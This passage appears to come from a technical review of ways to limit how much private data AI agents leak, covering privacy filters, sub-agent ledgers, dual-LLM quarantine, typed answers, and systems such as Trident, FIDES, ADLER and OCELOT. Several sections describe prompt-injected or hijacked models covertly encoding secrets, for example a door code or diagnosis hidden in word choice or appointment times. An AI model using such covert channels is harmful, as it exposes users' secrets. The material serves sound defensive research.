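Each step up can provably allow arbitrarily more releases under the same guarantee. The proofs use artificial processes designed to make the missing information valuable. In one process, most messages contain only a random marker, but one marker in a thousand makes the next message reveal the whole database. A filter at the mechanism level detects that the next method is unsafe and stops just before it. A filter at the specification level has to set the number of messages without that information. If δ is one in a billion, it can't safely plan even a second message, because that message has a one in a thousand chance of revealing the whole database.

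In another process, about one release in 700 has a privacy loss of 1 in one direction or the other, and the rest have none. A filter that uses the outputs stops after the first loss, so the total never exceeds 1. If the filter uses only the methods, it can't detect the first loss, so it has to allow for two losses, and the chance of two is far above one in a billion.

| Process | Filter with less information | Filter with more information |
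|---|---|---|
| Unsafe method, visible one step ahead | Specification: at most 1.001 releases | Mechanism: at least 631 releases |
| Rare loss, visible only in the output | Mechanism: at most 1.54 releases | Realisation: at least 415 releases |

These figures are averages that exclude the longest-running fraction δ of runs. Including those runs would make the comparison meaningless, because a filter that allows everything with probability δ and nothing otherwise satisfies any (ε, δ) limit.

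Odometers show similar gaps. Taylor and colleagues measure the largest amount by which the reported bound exceeds the true loss during an interaction. In one example, the average of this excess grows at least in proportion to *t*^1.5 for a specification-level odometer, where *t* is the number of releases, but stays below a constant for a mechanism-level one. In another, it grows with √*t* at the mechanism level and never exceeds 2 at the realisation level.

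The results don't show that ordinary agents would gain this much. Taylor and colleagues also note that calculating the loss of an actual output can take much more work than using the known ε of the method that produced it.

### When stopping gives the secret away

A filter that looks at outputs can also leak. Suppose the user limits the pointwise leakage about the diagnosis to 2 bits, and the travel site asks "Is it epilepsy?" A "no" leaves seven of the eight possible diagnoses and leaks 0.19 bits, while a "yes" leaks all 3 bits. A careless filter works out the true answer, sends it if it fits the limit and refuses otherwise. It sends every "no" and refuses every "yes", so a refusal means yes. The site can ask about six of the eight diseases in turn, and a refusal reveals the diagnosis of any user who has one of those six.

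The remedy is to decide whether to refuse before looking at the answer. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) describes a filter by Mingen Pan that checks every possible output and rejects a request if any of them would exceed the limit. This filter would refuse the question about epilepsy for every user, so the refusal would reveal nothing. It would still let the assistant name the department, because each of the four answers leaks exactly 2 bits. If a refusal can depend on the secret, the ledger should count it as another output. If a clinic may receive one of four bookings or a refusal, there are five possible outputs, and the maximum leakage rises from 2 bits to about 2.3.

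Pan's filter is too strict for common kinds of noise. Gaussian noise, for example, always leaves a tiny chance of a very large privacy loss, so the filter would reject every request. Taylor and colleagues show that a looser rule, which checks before each release whether the chance of exceeding ε is at most δ, fails completely.

In the earlier example, the assistant sends the travel site the whole door code with probability one in a million and otherwise sends a fixed message. If δ is one in a million, the first message passes the check. After each harmless message, the loss so far is still zero, so the next message passes too. After a million messages, the site has the code with probability 63%. Since the filter stops only once the code has been revealed, the site eventually gets it with certainty. The rule checks each message correctly but doesn't add up the risks from earlier messages.

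Taylor and colleagues give a valid filter that decides one step ahead. Before it reads the current output, it decides whether to accept another request after this one, assuming the worst possible request, so the decision to stop doesn't depend on the newest output. The designer also has to set a maximum number of releases, because part of the allowed δ covers a small risk at every step. For the door-code messages with a total δ of one in a thousand, the conditions allow at most 999 messages, about as many as adding up the individual risks would allow.

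In a simulation with Gaussian noise, this filter usually ran longer than filters based only on the methods. It was slightly more likely than a Rényi filter to stop in some early rounds, when an unlucky output used up much of the limit.

*An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* shows that the door-code failure is a general problem. After each harmless message, the loss so far is zero and the future looks the same as before. A deterministic filter that uses only these two facts must make the same decision every time, so it either blocks the first message or lets the agent continue until the code is revealed. A filter that also counts the messages avoids this problem.

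Randomness can also let a filter allow more releases. Suppose one useful message has a 1.5 in a million chance of revealing the code, many harmless releases would follow it, and δ is one in a million. A deterministic filter at the specification level must refuse the message. A filter that allows it with probability two thirds has an overall risk of exactly one in a million. Taylor and colleagues prove that such randomness can allow arbitrarily more releases. But users whose message is allowed still face a risk of 1.5 in a million.

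### Sub-agents in parallel

An assistant may hand work to several sub-agents that run at the same time. The travel site could question one of them, use its reply to choose a question for another, and return to the first. Ordinary composition theorems assume that each release ends before the next begins, but here the conversations overlap, and each sub-agent remembers its earlier turns.

Research on concurrent composition covers this case. Salil Vadhan and Tianhao Wang proved in 2021 that if every session satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, interleaving the sessions doesn't increase privacy loss beyond the usual composition bounds. Xin Lyu, and separately Vadhan and Wanrong Zhang, extended this result to guarantees that use a nonzero δ or Rényi divergences. Samuel Haney and colleagues showed in 2023 that filters and odometers for single releases also work for interleaved sessions under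 these measures.

These theorems require that each sub-agent's guarantee hold against any sequence of questions and that the sub-agents draw their noise independently. Otherwise, one sub-agent could send a random bit and another could send the secret bit XORed with it, which would reveal the secret only when the two messages are combined. Bounds from counting possible outputs hold regardless of what the sub-agents share or remember, so they need no separate theorem for interleaving.

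The theorems give the total for all sessions, so the sub-agents need a shared limit. If 20 sub-agents each have their own 1-bit budget for the door code, the travel site can ask each for a different binary digit and recover the whole code without any sub-agent exceeding its limit. The designer could instead divide the budget in advance, for example by giving three sub-agents 2 bits each from a total of 6. This is safe without further coordination, but a sub-agent that needs 3 bits has to stop even if the others have revealed nothing.

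A shared ledger avoids that waste, but it must check how many bits remain and reserve the bits needed in one indivisible step. Otherwise two sub-agents could both read that 1 bit remains and both use it. The ledger must also cover the whole session, as Lahjouji and Colaco stress. They call composition the most important technical gap in the privacy of data agents, because no framework yet combines a differential-privacy budget, access-control decisions and protections for retrieved documents into one guarantee for a whole task.

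### Recipients who compare notes

A single budget for all recipients assumes that they share everything they receive, while separate budgets assume that they share nothing. In *Adaptive Privacy of Sequential Data Releases Under Collusion*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) require each release to keep the Shannon leakage to its own recipient below one limit and the leakage to all recipients so far, if they pooled their data, below another. The pooled limit also covers any smaller group, since part of the data can't reveal more than all of it.

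Suppose the clinic has learned the department, which is 2 bits. The user allows the travel site 1 bit on its own and the two recipients 2 bits together. The assistant may tell the site whether the department is cardiology or neurology. This leaks 1 bit to the site, but the clinic already knows it. The assistant must not answer a question that separates the two diseases within each department. That answer would also leak only 1 bit to the site, but the site and the clinic could together identify the disease.

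Taylor and colleagues show that reusing earlier releases can reduce the pooled leakage. Suppose the clinic and the travel site ask the same yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely, and the assistant's noisy reply is right 90% of the time. One reply leaks 0.53 bits. If the assistant adds fresh noise for each recipient, the two replies together leak 0.74 bits. If it sends both recipients the same noisy reply, the pooled leakage stays at 0.53 bits and the reply is still right 90% of the time.

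For other requests, their algorithm searches for the most useful release that meets both limits, given everything already sent. It finds the best release if usefulness means a small average error, but may not if usefulness means Shannon information about the requested value. In tests on real data, it reduced pooled leakage with little or no loss of usefulness. The algorithm requires the joint probabilities of the data, the request and all earlier releases, which a designer would rarely know for an agent that writes free text.

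Separate limits also make refusals harder to handle. If the assistant refuses the travel site because the clinic has used up the pooled limit, the refusal reveals information to the site about the clinic's dealings with the user. The pooled limit already covers this, since the site and the clinic together could have worked out the refusal from the clinic's messages, but the site's own limit has to count the refusal as an additional output.

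### Agents in sequence

Sub-agents can also work in a chain. One might summarise the user's file, another plan the trip from the summary, and a third write to the travel site. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) studies chains in which each agent sees only its own secret, public data and the previous agent's output. The observer sees only the last agent's output.

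They assume that the secrets are independent and that the output of agent *i* leaks at most ε_*i* of Shannon information about that agent's own secret. (Here ε limits Shannon leakage, not privacy loss.) They prove that the last of *N* outputs leaks at most

2^(*N* − 1) × ε₁ + 2^(*N* − 2) × ε₂ + … + ε_*N*

about all the secrets together. For five agents with a limit of 0.1 bits each, the bound is 3.1 bits. Asif and Amiri conclude that leakage can grow exponentially along the chain and that the first agents matter most.

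The data-processing inequality gives a reason for doubt. It states that processing an output without access to a secret cannot increase the information the output contains about that secret. The later agents know nothing about the first agent's secret beyond what its output contains, so the last output can leak at most 0.1 bits about it, while the bound allows 1.6 bits for the same agent.

Limits on each secret separately don't settle the matter, because an output can reveal how two secrets are related without revealing either one. But the chain rule gives a bound for all of them together. Writing *O* for outputs and *S* for secrets,

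I(*O*_*N*; *S*₁, …, *S*_*N*) = I(*O*_*N*; *S*_*N*) + I(*O*_*N*; *S*₁, …, *S*_*N*−1 | *S*_*N*).

The first term on the right is at most ε_*N*. The second term is at most what the previous output leaks about the earlier secrets, because the last agent learns about them only from that output. Applying the same step to each earlier agent gives a total of at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_*N*, or 0.5 bits for the five agents.

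Asif and Amiri use the same tools but apply the chain rule from the first agent onwards. At each stage of their proof, they count earlier agents' leakage again, which produces the powers of two. Their theorem is true, but its limit is six times higher than necessary in this example. Under their assumptions, leakage to someone who sees only the last output doesn't grow exponentially.

An observer who also sees intermediate outputs can learn much more. For example, one sub-agent might send a random number to a second, which uses it to encrypt the door code and outputs the result. Neither message alone leaks anything about the code, so both agents satisfy a limit of zero, but anyone who reads both messages in a shared log can recover the code.

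Asif and Amiri also propose a training method called MINE-Reg, which penalises each agent for leaking its own secret. A second neural network, the critic, estimates the leakage by learning to distinguish real pairs of outputs and secrets from shuffled ones. The agents then learn to do the task while keeping this estimate low.

They tested chains of two to five small Qwen and LLaMA models on medical and financial questions and on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of privacy-sensitive actions. The table shows the results for LLaMA-7B on the medical questions. The number before each arrow is the result with ordinary training, and the number after it is the result with MINE-Reg.

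| Agents | Average estimated leakage per agent (nats) | Attacker fails to infer the secret | Harmless questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 → 0.06 | 42% → 81% | 95% → 89% |
| 5 | 1.05 → 0.14 | 21% → 70% | 87% → 81% |

Asif and Amiri's theorem predicts amplification in how much the last output leaks about all the agents' secrets. The rise from 0.49 to 1.05 nats, which they present as evidence of this, is in the average amount each agent leaks about its own secret. The rise is also only about twofold, whereas the factor in their bound grows from 3 to 31.

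The training made attacks harder in these tests, although some reported gains are doubtful. On PrivacyLens, Asif and Amiri define overall success as the share of helpful actions multiplied by the share of blocked attacks. For two Qwen-2B agents with ordinary training, those shares are 90% and 39%, which gives 35%, but their table lists 12%. The 65% they list for MINE-Reg matches the formula, so the improvement by that formula is less than twofold instead of more than fivefold.

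Even with MINE-Reg, the attacker inferred the secret in 30% of cases against the five-agent LLaMA-7B chain. The critic's estimate also can't be counted toward a leakage budget with a proven limit, because the method estimates a lower bound on leakage and a better critic might give a higher estimate.

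## Limits that hold whatever the model does

A program outside the model can limit leakage without relying on any estimate of how the model behaves. The simplest way is to let the agent send only one of *N* fixed outputs, which reveals at most log₂ *N* bits by the capacity theorem. This limit holds even if an attacker controls the model, provided that the program works correctly and the recipient observes nothing else.

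### Counting outputs

The number of possible outputs depends on how much freedom the program gives the model:

| What the agent may send | Possible outputs | Maximum leakage | Highest chance of guessing the door code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | 2 in a million |
| One of 256 options | 256 | 8 bits | about 1 in 3,900 |
| 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10²⁵⁰ | about 830 bits | certainty |

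Fifty tokens of free text can encode 41 door codes, and even two tokens can encode one. If the assistant asks the clinic "Is Tuesday free?", the message may be harmless, but no program can determine whether the model chose Tuesday over Wednesday to signal something. For the limit to hold whatever the model does, the ledger must base its count on every message the model could have sent, so any budget that protects the door code would block all free text.

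*L3M* suggests deducting less from the budget for text by counting the message's length after lossless compression with a fixed compressor. Common phrases would then use few bits and unusual ones many. A cap on the compressed length still limits the number of possible messages, because at most 2^*B* messages can compress to *B* bits or fewer if no compressed message is the beginning of another. But even at 2 bits per token, 50 tokens would use 100 bits, five times the information in the door code.

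A template reduces the count much further. Suppose a program writes the question to the clinic, and the model only fills in one of five weekdays and either "morning" or "afternoon". The ten possible messages can leak 3.3 bits. The clinic's chance of guessing the door code rises to at most 10 in a million. The diagnosis contains only 3 bits, however, so a hijacked model could encode all of it in the choice of appointment time. Limiting the number of possible outputs protects long secrets much better than short ones. To keep the appointment time from revealing the diagnosis, the designer would need to have a component that hasn't read the file choose the time.

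### Choosing from a menu

An appendix to *L3M* describes a way to use such small choices in larger tasks. It splits the work between a parent agent that holds the private data but has no network access and a child agent that has network access but no private data:

1. The parent sends the child a task description of *k* bytes.
2. The child does its research in public and returns a menu of *N* options.
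3. The parent picks an option and sends back its number.

The parent can read any amount of private data before it picks. In the running example, the child could return 16 hotels, and the parent could pick the one nearest to a neurology ward. This choice leaks at most 4 bits, so the travel site's chance of guessing the door code is at most 16 in a million, but the choice could still reveal the whole diagnosis.

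The task description can leak far more than the choice. In one of the paper's examples, the description is a 49-character request for recent work on a mathematical method, which the ledger would count as 392 bits at 8 bits per character. If the parent sends the description before reading any private data, it counts as zero bits because it can't depend on that data.

Leakage also adds up over repeated choices. Five choices among 16 options can carry up to 20 bits, slightly more than the door code contains. If the parent can stop early, the number of choices also carries information. There are then 1,118,481 possible sequences of zero to five choices, which raises the maximum to 20.1 bits.

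The ledger would keep two totals for each kind of private data, such as payroll records. One counts the bytes of that data the agent has read, and the other counts all the bytes the agent has sent since it first read any of that data. The leakage is at most the smaller total, by the proposition in the appendix. For example, an agent that reads 64 bytes of private data and then sends two 50-byte requests has leaked at most 64 bytes. The ledger must compare the totals only at the end, because if it took the smaller number for each request separately, it would count 50 bytes for each and get 100.

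The limit on bytes read follows from the data-processing inequality, since an agent can't reveal more about a file than it has taken in. This limit helps protect a large secret, such as a company's source code, if the agent reads only a small part of it. It doesn't help with the six-digit door code, which takes up 6 bytes (48 bits) when stored as text but contains only 19.9 bits of information. Only the limit on what the agent sends can protect a secret that short.

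The proposition holds only if the ledger records every route by which information enters or leaves the agent. The design treats data from an unknown source as private, and counts each message in full against every kind of private data the agent has read, because the message could encode any of it. The menu also requires the child to already know what each number means. If the parent adds its own text to an option, the ledger must count that text. Messages also need a fixed length, because a varying length can carry information.

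The version of L3M that the paper implements and tests includes none of this. It limits what agents may access and spend, but not how much information they reveal, so there is no evidence yet on how many ordinary tasks would fit into menus.

### A working count of incoming influence

*Trident* (2026) describes a system that does count bits, although it limits how much untrusted data can influence an agent, not how much private data gets out. Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever a caterer's email requires. The model that plans the actions never receives the email. It can send questions about the email to a second model, and a program called the reference monitor passes back only answers from a fixed, finite set. The monitor counts each answer's capacity against a budget of β bits. It counts signals such as failed queries and blocked tool calls against a separate budget of σ bits, because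 an attacker could trigger them deliberately.

If the trusted inputs and the random choices stay fixed, an attacker who controls the email can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) observable courses of action. When β+σ is 8 bits, that is 256 courses of action. The proofs are machine-checked and don't assume that any of the models behaves correctly. On a new benchmark of 45 tasks, the system completed between 54% and 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model, and its average was higher than that of any other defence tested. Agents can therefore do useful work through an interface that limits and counts the information passing through it.

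The same count doesn't protect the user's secrets. An administrator may declare the user's private files trusted, and trusted content goes straight to the planning model without counting against the budget. Once that model has read the door code, only the system's rules about recipients and tool calls can keep the code from reaching the travel site. To limit leakage, a designer would have to keep the private file away from the planning model too and count every answer about it against the budget.

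### Typed answers from a quarantined model

FIDES, the label-based system by Costa and colleagues, can already keep a private file away from the planning model, though it has no running budget. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes. In this pattern, a privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model without tools reads that data, and the privileged model can pass the results around by name without seeing them.

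FIDES also lets the planning model get some information about hidden data. The planning model can send the quarantined model a question and a type for the answer, such as "yes or no" or "one of these four words". Constrained decoding limits the quarantined model's output to tokens that fit the type. FIDES adds the type to the answer's security label, so a policy can release answers whose types have few possible values while blocking free text from the same source.

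In the running example, the planner could query the quarantined model for which of the four departments the user needs. The answer's type allows only four values, so the answer reveals at most 2 bits, even if malicious instructions in the file take over the model. A policy could therefore release the answer to the clinic, although those instructions could still make the model return the wrong department.

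To limit leakage, the type must have a small, fixed number of values. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) also restricts what a quarantined agent can pass on, but it permits any integer. This restriction helps against prompt injection because an integer can't contain a written instruction, but the agent could still reveal the door code, which is an integer.

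FIDES's labels also don't record how many answers have been combined. When the planner combines two pieces of data, FIDES gives the result the narrowest type that covers both. Two yes-or-no answers combined still have the type "yes or no", and so do 20, which are enough to reveal the door code. Limiting the total information revealed would need a separate counter.

### What FIDES proves

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking guarantees explicit secrecy. This means that if the agent carries out the same sequence of actions on two sets of data that differ only in their secrets, the public results must be the same. Explicit secrecy rules out copying the door code into an email, because the same action would produce different emails for different codes.

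Explicit secrecy doesn't cover which sequence of actions the agent chooses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked example of this kind of gap. An agent asks a quarantined model a question, then sends the constant 1 for one answer and the constant 0 for another. Neither constant comes from the protected data, so neither carries its label. Each action would also have the same effect whatever the data contained, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy even though the recipient learns the answer.

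A budget for such an agent would have to count every visible choice of action as well as every released value. If the agent can choose among ten visible actions at each step, its choices over 20 steps can reveal 66 bits. Costa and colleagues accept the gap to keep the system usable.

In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, no attacks succeeded against FIDES with its policies enforced, while 152 succeeded against an unprotected agent. These results are weak evidence about leakage through typed answers, because the tests ran without constrained decoding. FIDES also hid only untrusted data from the planner, so the planner could still see data that was confidential but trusted.

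*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends label tracking to agents that run command-line programs. The system records which files and websites a command reads, combines their labels and checks them before the command changes any protected file or contacts any server. It treats even a request to read a web page as a disclosure, because the address can carry private data. None of the attacks in the tests succeeded when the system blocked every action that broke the policy.

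That protection made it harder to complete tasks that combined untrusted and confidential information. Agents completed 21 of 27 runs of these tasks when an ideal approver decided on the blocked actions, but only 6 when nobody could approve them. The approver sees where the data would go, but the system doesn't measure how much the data would reveal.

The policy in these tests also has an exception that lets agents send confidential information anywhere if they have read only trusted data. The exception is based on the assumption that the user wants such disclosures, so the policy does not catch accidental leaks like those that the Singapore and Korea institutes observed. Kim and colleagues note that removing the exception would catch these leaks but require more approvals.

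### Charging for free text

Free text uses a lot of the leakage budget under counting, because counting includes everything the model could have written. *Answer-Only Disclosure* presents a protocol called ADLER that instead deducts from the budget according to how much the private data changes the probability of each token. Text that a model without the private data would have written anyway uses none of the budget, however long it is.

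ADLER combines a small model on the user's device, which can read a private document, with a large cloud model. The cloud model receives only a public view that the user has approved, for example the question without the document. The two models then write the answer together:

1. The cloud model proposes the next few tokens of the answer. For each position it also sends a list of the most likely tokens and their probabilities.
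2. The device turns this list into a public reference, a probability distribution over all possible tokens. Tokens that aren't on the list share the small remaining probability equally.
3. The small model gives each token *x* a score *s*(*x*). In one version, the score shows how much more likely the token becomes when the small model can read the private document.
4. The device tilts the public reference *p*(*x*) towards tokens with high scores. The new probability is proportional to *p*(*x*) × e^(λ*s*(*x*)), where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 the private document has no influence.
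5. The ledger calculates the charge for this tilt. If the charge exceeds the remaining budget, the device reduces λ until it fits.
6. The device samples a token. If it matches the cloud's proposal, the device moves on to the next position. Otherwise it sends the cloud the answer so far, and the cloud continues from there.

The charge for a token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tilted distribution *q* and the public reference *p*:

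sum over all tokens *x* of *q*(*x*) × ln( *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*) ).

Suppose the answer has reached the words "Please book an appointment with", and the public reference gives each of the clinic's four departments a probability of 25%. If the device raises "neurology" to 100%, it uses ln 4, or 1.39 nats (2 bits), of the leakage budget. With only 1 nat left, it could raise neurology to 91%, so about one patient in eleven would go to the wrong department. With no budget left, it would have to pick a department at random. If the reference had given neurology only 1%, raising it to 100% would have used 4.6 nats.

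### Why the cloud sees only the answer

The ledger counts only the information leaked through the answer, so the device must not send the cloud any other information about the document. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up large models, breaks this rule. A small model on the device drafts several tokens, and a large model in the cloud accepts or rejects them. If the small model has processed a bank statement, its draft may contain the account balance. Even if the large model rejects the draft and the balance never appears in the answer, the cloud has already received it.

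*Answer-Only Disclosure* also ran its planted-code test on speculative decoding with private drafts. The code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of the 48 sessions with a request for it, the cloud received all six digits in rejected drafts. The count excludes sessions in which only some of the digits leaked. Under ADLER, the cloud never received the code except through the answer.

Using the cloud's own random drafts would avoid sending private drafts, but it would make the ledger unreliable. Suppose the cloud draws "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the private document shifts the desired probabilities to 60% and 40%. The device produces these probabilities by keeping every "yes" and changing one "no" in five to "yes". The divergence for the answer token alone is only 0.02 nats. But if the cloud drew "no" and sees "yes" in the answer, the change proves that the document had an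 influence, because without the document the device would have kept the draft. The divergence for the draft and answer together is therefore infinite, even though the draft alone reveals nothing.

ADLER avoids both problems. The cloud proposes its single most likely token at each position, and the device uses its own private randomness to choose each token of the answer. The device sends only prefixes of the answer, and where each prefix ends depends only on the answer and the cloud's proposals. Anyone with the public view, the final answer and the cloud's replies could therefore reconstruct every message the device sends. The researchers reconstructed the messages in all 57,372 transcripts and found no differences from the originals. The argument holds whatever either model does, even if a malicious cloud sends false probabilities, but it relies on the software on the user's device and doesn't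 cover timing.

### The ledger theorem

For every private document and every strategy of the cloud, the theorem states that

D( transcript with the document ‖ transcript of the public reference ) ≤ β,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β is the budget in nats. The second transcript comes from the same protocol with λ = 0 throughout. The cloud's random choices must not depend on the private document beyond what the public view reveals.

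The proof uses the chain rule, which gives the divergence for a whole answer as the sum of the token charges, averaged over possible answers. The ledger keeps that sum at or below β for every answer, so the average can't exceed β either. The transcript reveals nothing beyond the public view, the cloud's own choices and the answer, so the same limit applies to it.

The theorem implies that the Shannon leakage about the document is at most β for any prior. If the device gives several answers about the same document, their budgets add, so ten answers at 4 nats each can leak up to 40 nats.

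The theorem also limits guessing. Suppose a secret has *m* equally likely values, given the public view. The public reference doesn't depend on the secret, so a guess based on it is right with probability 1/*m*. The cloud's actual chance *x* of guessing correctly must satisfy

*x* × ln(*m* *x*) + (1 − *x*) × ln( (1 − *x*) / (1 − 1/*m*) ) ≤ β.

For the door code, a budget of 4 nats limits the chance of a correct guess to 34%. Keeping that chance below one in a thousand would require a budget of 0.006 nats, at which the answer could barely depend on the code.

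These guarantees are much weaker than those from counting outputs. Four nats equal 5.8 bits, and a limit of 5.8 bits on the number of outputs would keep the chance of guessing the code below 55 in a million. ADLER's charge is an average, like Shannon leakage, so its guarantee has to allow for an answer that reveals the whole code a third of the time and nothing otherwise.

The ledger can also charge a higher-order Rényi divergence. With order 2 and a budget of 4 nats, the chance of guessing the code is at most about 0.7%, by the same argument. The paper notes that this stricter charge makes answers less useful, and its experiments used the ordinary divergence.

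The bound can also overstate a leak. The neurology booking uses 1.39 nats of the budget. At that level, the formula gives an upper limit of 86% on the clinic's chance of guessing the diagnosis, but the actual chance is 50%. If the user insisted on a proven limit of 50%, the budget would have to be 0.41 nats, which is too small for the assistant to book the right department with certainty.

### What the charges buy

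The researchers tested ADLER on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They treated the numbers as private and replaced them with placeholders in the public view. The cloud model could work out a method but couldn't calculate the result. The small model had the numbers but often reasoned badly. The table shows the results for the smaller of two local models.

| Method | Correct answers | Average charge (nats) |
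|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone, numbers hidden | 2% | 0 |
| Small model alone, on the device | 41% | 0 |
| Cloud writes a program, device runs it | 69% | 0 |
| ADLER, budget of 16 nats | 2% | 16 |
| ADLER, budget of 32 nats | 7% | 32 |
| ADLER, budget of 64 nats | 53% | 59 |
| ADLER, no limit | 83% | 72 |
| Cloud model alone, with the full problem | 92% | no limit on leakage |

The results for 32 and 64 nats come from a single run, and the others are averages over three runs. With the larger local model, ADLER without a limit answered 85% correctly at an average charge of 52 nats.

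A budget of 16 nats is more than enough to reveal a door code, but here it gave the user almost no benefit. The user would have done far better with the small model alone, which sends nothing to the cloud. Once the budget runs out, the device has to follow the public reference, which has access only to the placeholders. The worked solutions also use the private numbers repeatedly, and the ledger counts every change in the token probabilities against the budget, whether or not it helps anyone infer the numbers. The 72 nats are an upper limit on the average leakage, so the actual average may be lower.

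Short answers use less of the leakage budget. On questions about private documents, half the answers used no more than 10 nats. On one set of these questions, where the cloud model received only the question, ADLER with a budget of 16 nats scored 0.157 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answer. The cloud model alone scored 0.097 and the small model alone scored 0.150, so the cloud model's help raised the small model's score by only 0.007.

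These models were all small, with 7 billion parameters in the cloud model and 0.5 and 1.5 billion in the local ones. The theorem holds for models of any size, but stronger ones could change both the accuracy and the charges. The larger local model, for example, solved 67% of the maths problems without help. ADLER also needs a cloud service that returns token probabilities and can continue a given text, and many commercial services don't offer everything it requires.

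For the maths problems, the best method with no leakage was to run the calculation on the device that held the data. The cloud model wrote a short program based on the placeholders, and the device ran it with the real numbers. The device sent back neither the result nor any error message. Since a program could send the numbers out itself, the researchers reran all the programs without network access and got the same answers. ADLER without a limit solved another 14% of the problems, with 72 nats of leakage counted for each.

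This method works only if fixed instructions can process the private data, which is harder for questions about free text. It would suit some of the assistant's tasks. For example, the assistant could download the travel site's full hotel list and use the diagnosis to filter it on the user's device. The site would then learn about the diagnosis only from the final booking.

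## Budgets with estimated costs

If a ledger sets its charges by counting every message a model could send, free text exceeds the budget, even though most messages contain no hidden code. If the assistant tells the clinic that the user has "a neurological condition" and asks whether Tuesday is free, an ordinary reader learns which department the user needs but nothing about the door. A designer could measure how much test readers infer from such messages and charge that amount. These charges, called calibrated costs, let an agent write normally, but the budget protects the user only as well as the measurements predict what real recipients can infer.

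### How OCELOT charges for a message

Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, describe a system that works this way. It runs on the user's device and intercepts everything the agent sends to outside services or to a remote language model:

1. A small language model, the defender, marks the sensitive parts of the message. It labels each part with a field, such as "diagnosis", and states whether the recipient needs it. It then proposes one of five operations: release the part unchanged, generalise it, substitute a template, redact it or drop it.
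2. A conventional program, the verifier, checks the labels against a rulebook for that type of task. The rulebook contains text patterns that always require a label and lists the data fields that each tool accepts.
3. The verifier looks up the cost of each operation for each field and adds up the costs.
4. It multiplies the sum by a weight for the recipient: 1 for a service that the task requires, 2 for a semi-trusted recipient and 4 for one that an attacker may control.
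5. If the result fits within the remaining budget, the verifier records it in a signed ledger and sends the message. Otherwise it tries more restrictive operations, and if none of them works, it blocks the message or asks the user.

An attacker could trick the defender with instructions hidden in a web page, so the defender has no control over the costs. The verifier charges each marked part the highest cost of any field it might contain, and it treats a part with a missing or malformed label as highest risk.

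Suppose a draft to the clinic contains the word "epilepsy" and the door code, and the budget is 4. Replacing "epilepsy" with "a neurological condition" and removing the code leaves a message that reveals 2 bits. If the costs are accurate, this message uses 2 units of the budget when the clinic is a required service and all 4 when it is semi-trusted. In a message to an untrusted travel site, that phrase would use 8 units, so the verifier would remove it.

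Because of these weights, the ledger's total is no longer a number of bits. A total of 4 could mean 4 bits sent to a required service or 1 bit sent to a hostile one. No weight is below 1, so the total is still at least as large as the leakage if the unweighted costs are, but the user can't use it to work out how likely any recipient is to guess the secret.

### How test attackers set the costs

For each combination of operation and field, Xie and Li generate at least 500 sample messages whose secrets they know. Two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 27B, act as attackers. Each reads the altered message and assigns a probability to every possible value of the secret. The leakage score is

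log₂( highest probability after the message / highest probability before it ).

Xie and Li take the higher of the two attackers' scores for each message and set the cost so that it should cover 95% of cases. They hold back a fifth of the samples to check the result.

This score equals the pointwise leakage if the attacker reasons correctly and all values are equally likely at first, which is the default assumption. With an uneven prior, the score can miss a leak, such as the dermatology booking at the clinic where half the patients have migraine. Xie and Li recalibrated the costs with realistic priors and found little change, but they used the same score, so they couldn't have detected such misses.

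### The proved claim and the measured one

Xie and Li prove that the total charges in the ledger never exceed the budget. Before each release, the verifier checks whether the new charge would push the total over the budget, and if so, it sends nothing and leaves the total unchanged. This guarantee holds even if an attacker fully controls the defender. It would also hold if every cost in the table were zero, so the theorem alone doesn't show that leakage is limited.

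The budget protects the user only if the charges are at least as large as the real leakage. Xie and Li say they have no theorem that guarantees this, so they test it instead. They bring in two stronger attackers, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had guessed 84% and 86% of the secrets in a separate test, compared with 71% and 73% for the original pair. The table shows how often the charge covered the leakage measured with each pair.

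| Operation | Original attackers | Stronger attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Generalise | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| Substitute a template | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Redact | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Drop | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 96.6% | 92.1% |

Coverage fell most for the two operations that leave an attacker information to reason from. When a charge was too low, the shortfall averaged only 0.06 bits. The verifier also adds a safety margin and runs a separate audit, which together raised coverage against the stronger attackers to 95.3%.

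These percentages apply to single charges. Xie and Li note that if each charge holds with 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all *n* charges hold is only 1 − 0.05*n*. For ten charges that is 50%, and for twenty it is zero. The actual confidence may be much higher, but an agent that sends many messages quickly loses the guarantee.

### Results

Xie and Li tested OCELOT on 500 synthetic tasks with an average of 14 steps each. They compared it with several other defences. These included CaMeL and RTBAS, which allow or block data flows without measuring them, and AgentDAM, a monitor that estimates the leakage of each release but doesn't enforce a limit. They measured the leakage with the stronger attackers.

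| System | Average measured leakage | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.31 bits | 91.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.52 bits | 62.3% |
| RTBAS | 1.18 bits | 80.5% |
| AgentDAM | 2.84 bits | 89.8% |
| AgentDAM with a ledger | 1.42 bits | 78.4% |
| OCELOT with fixed rules in place of the defender | 1.07 bits | 81.9% |

Adding a ledger to AgentDAM halved its leakage, but it completed fewer tasks because it could only send a message in full or block it. OCELOT with fixed rules leaked less and completed more tasks, without using a language model to label the text. Much of OCELOT's advantage therefore seems to come from being able to send a vaguer version of a message.

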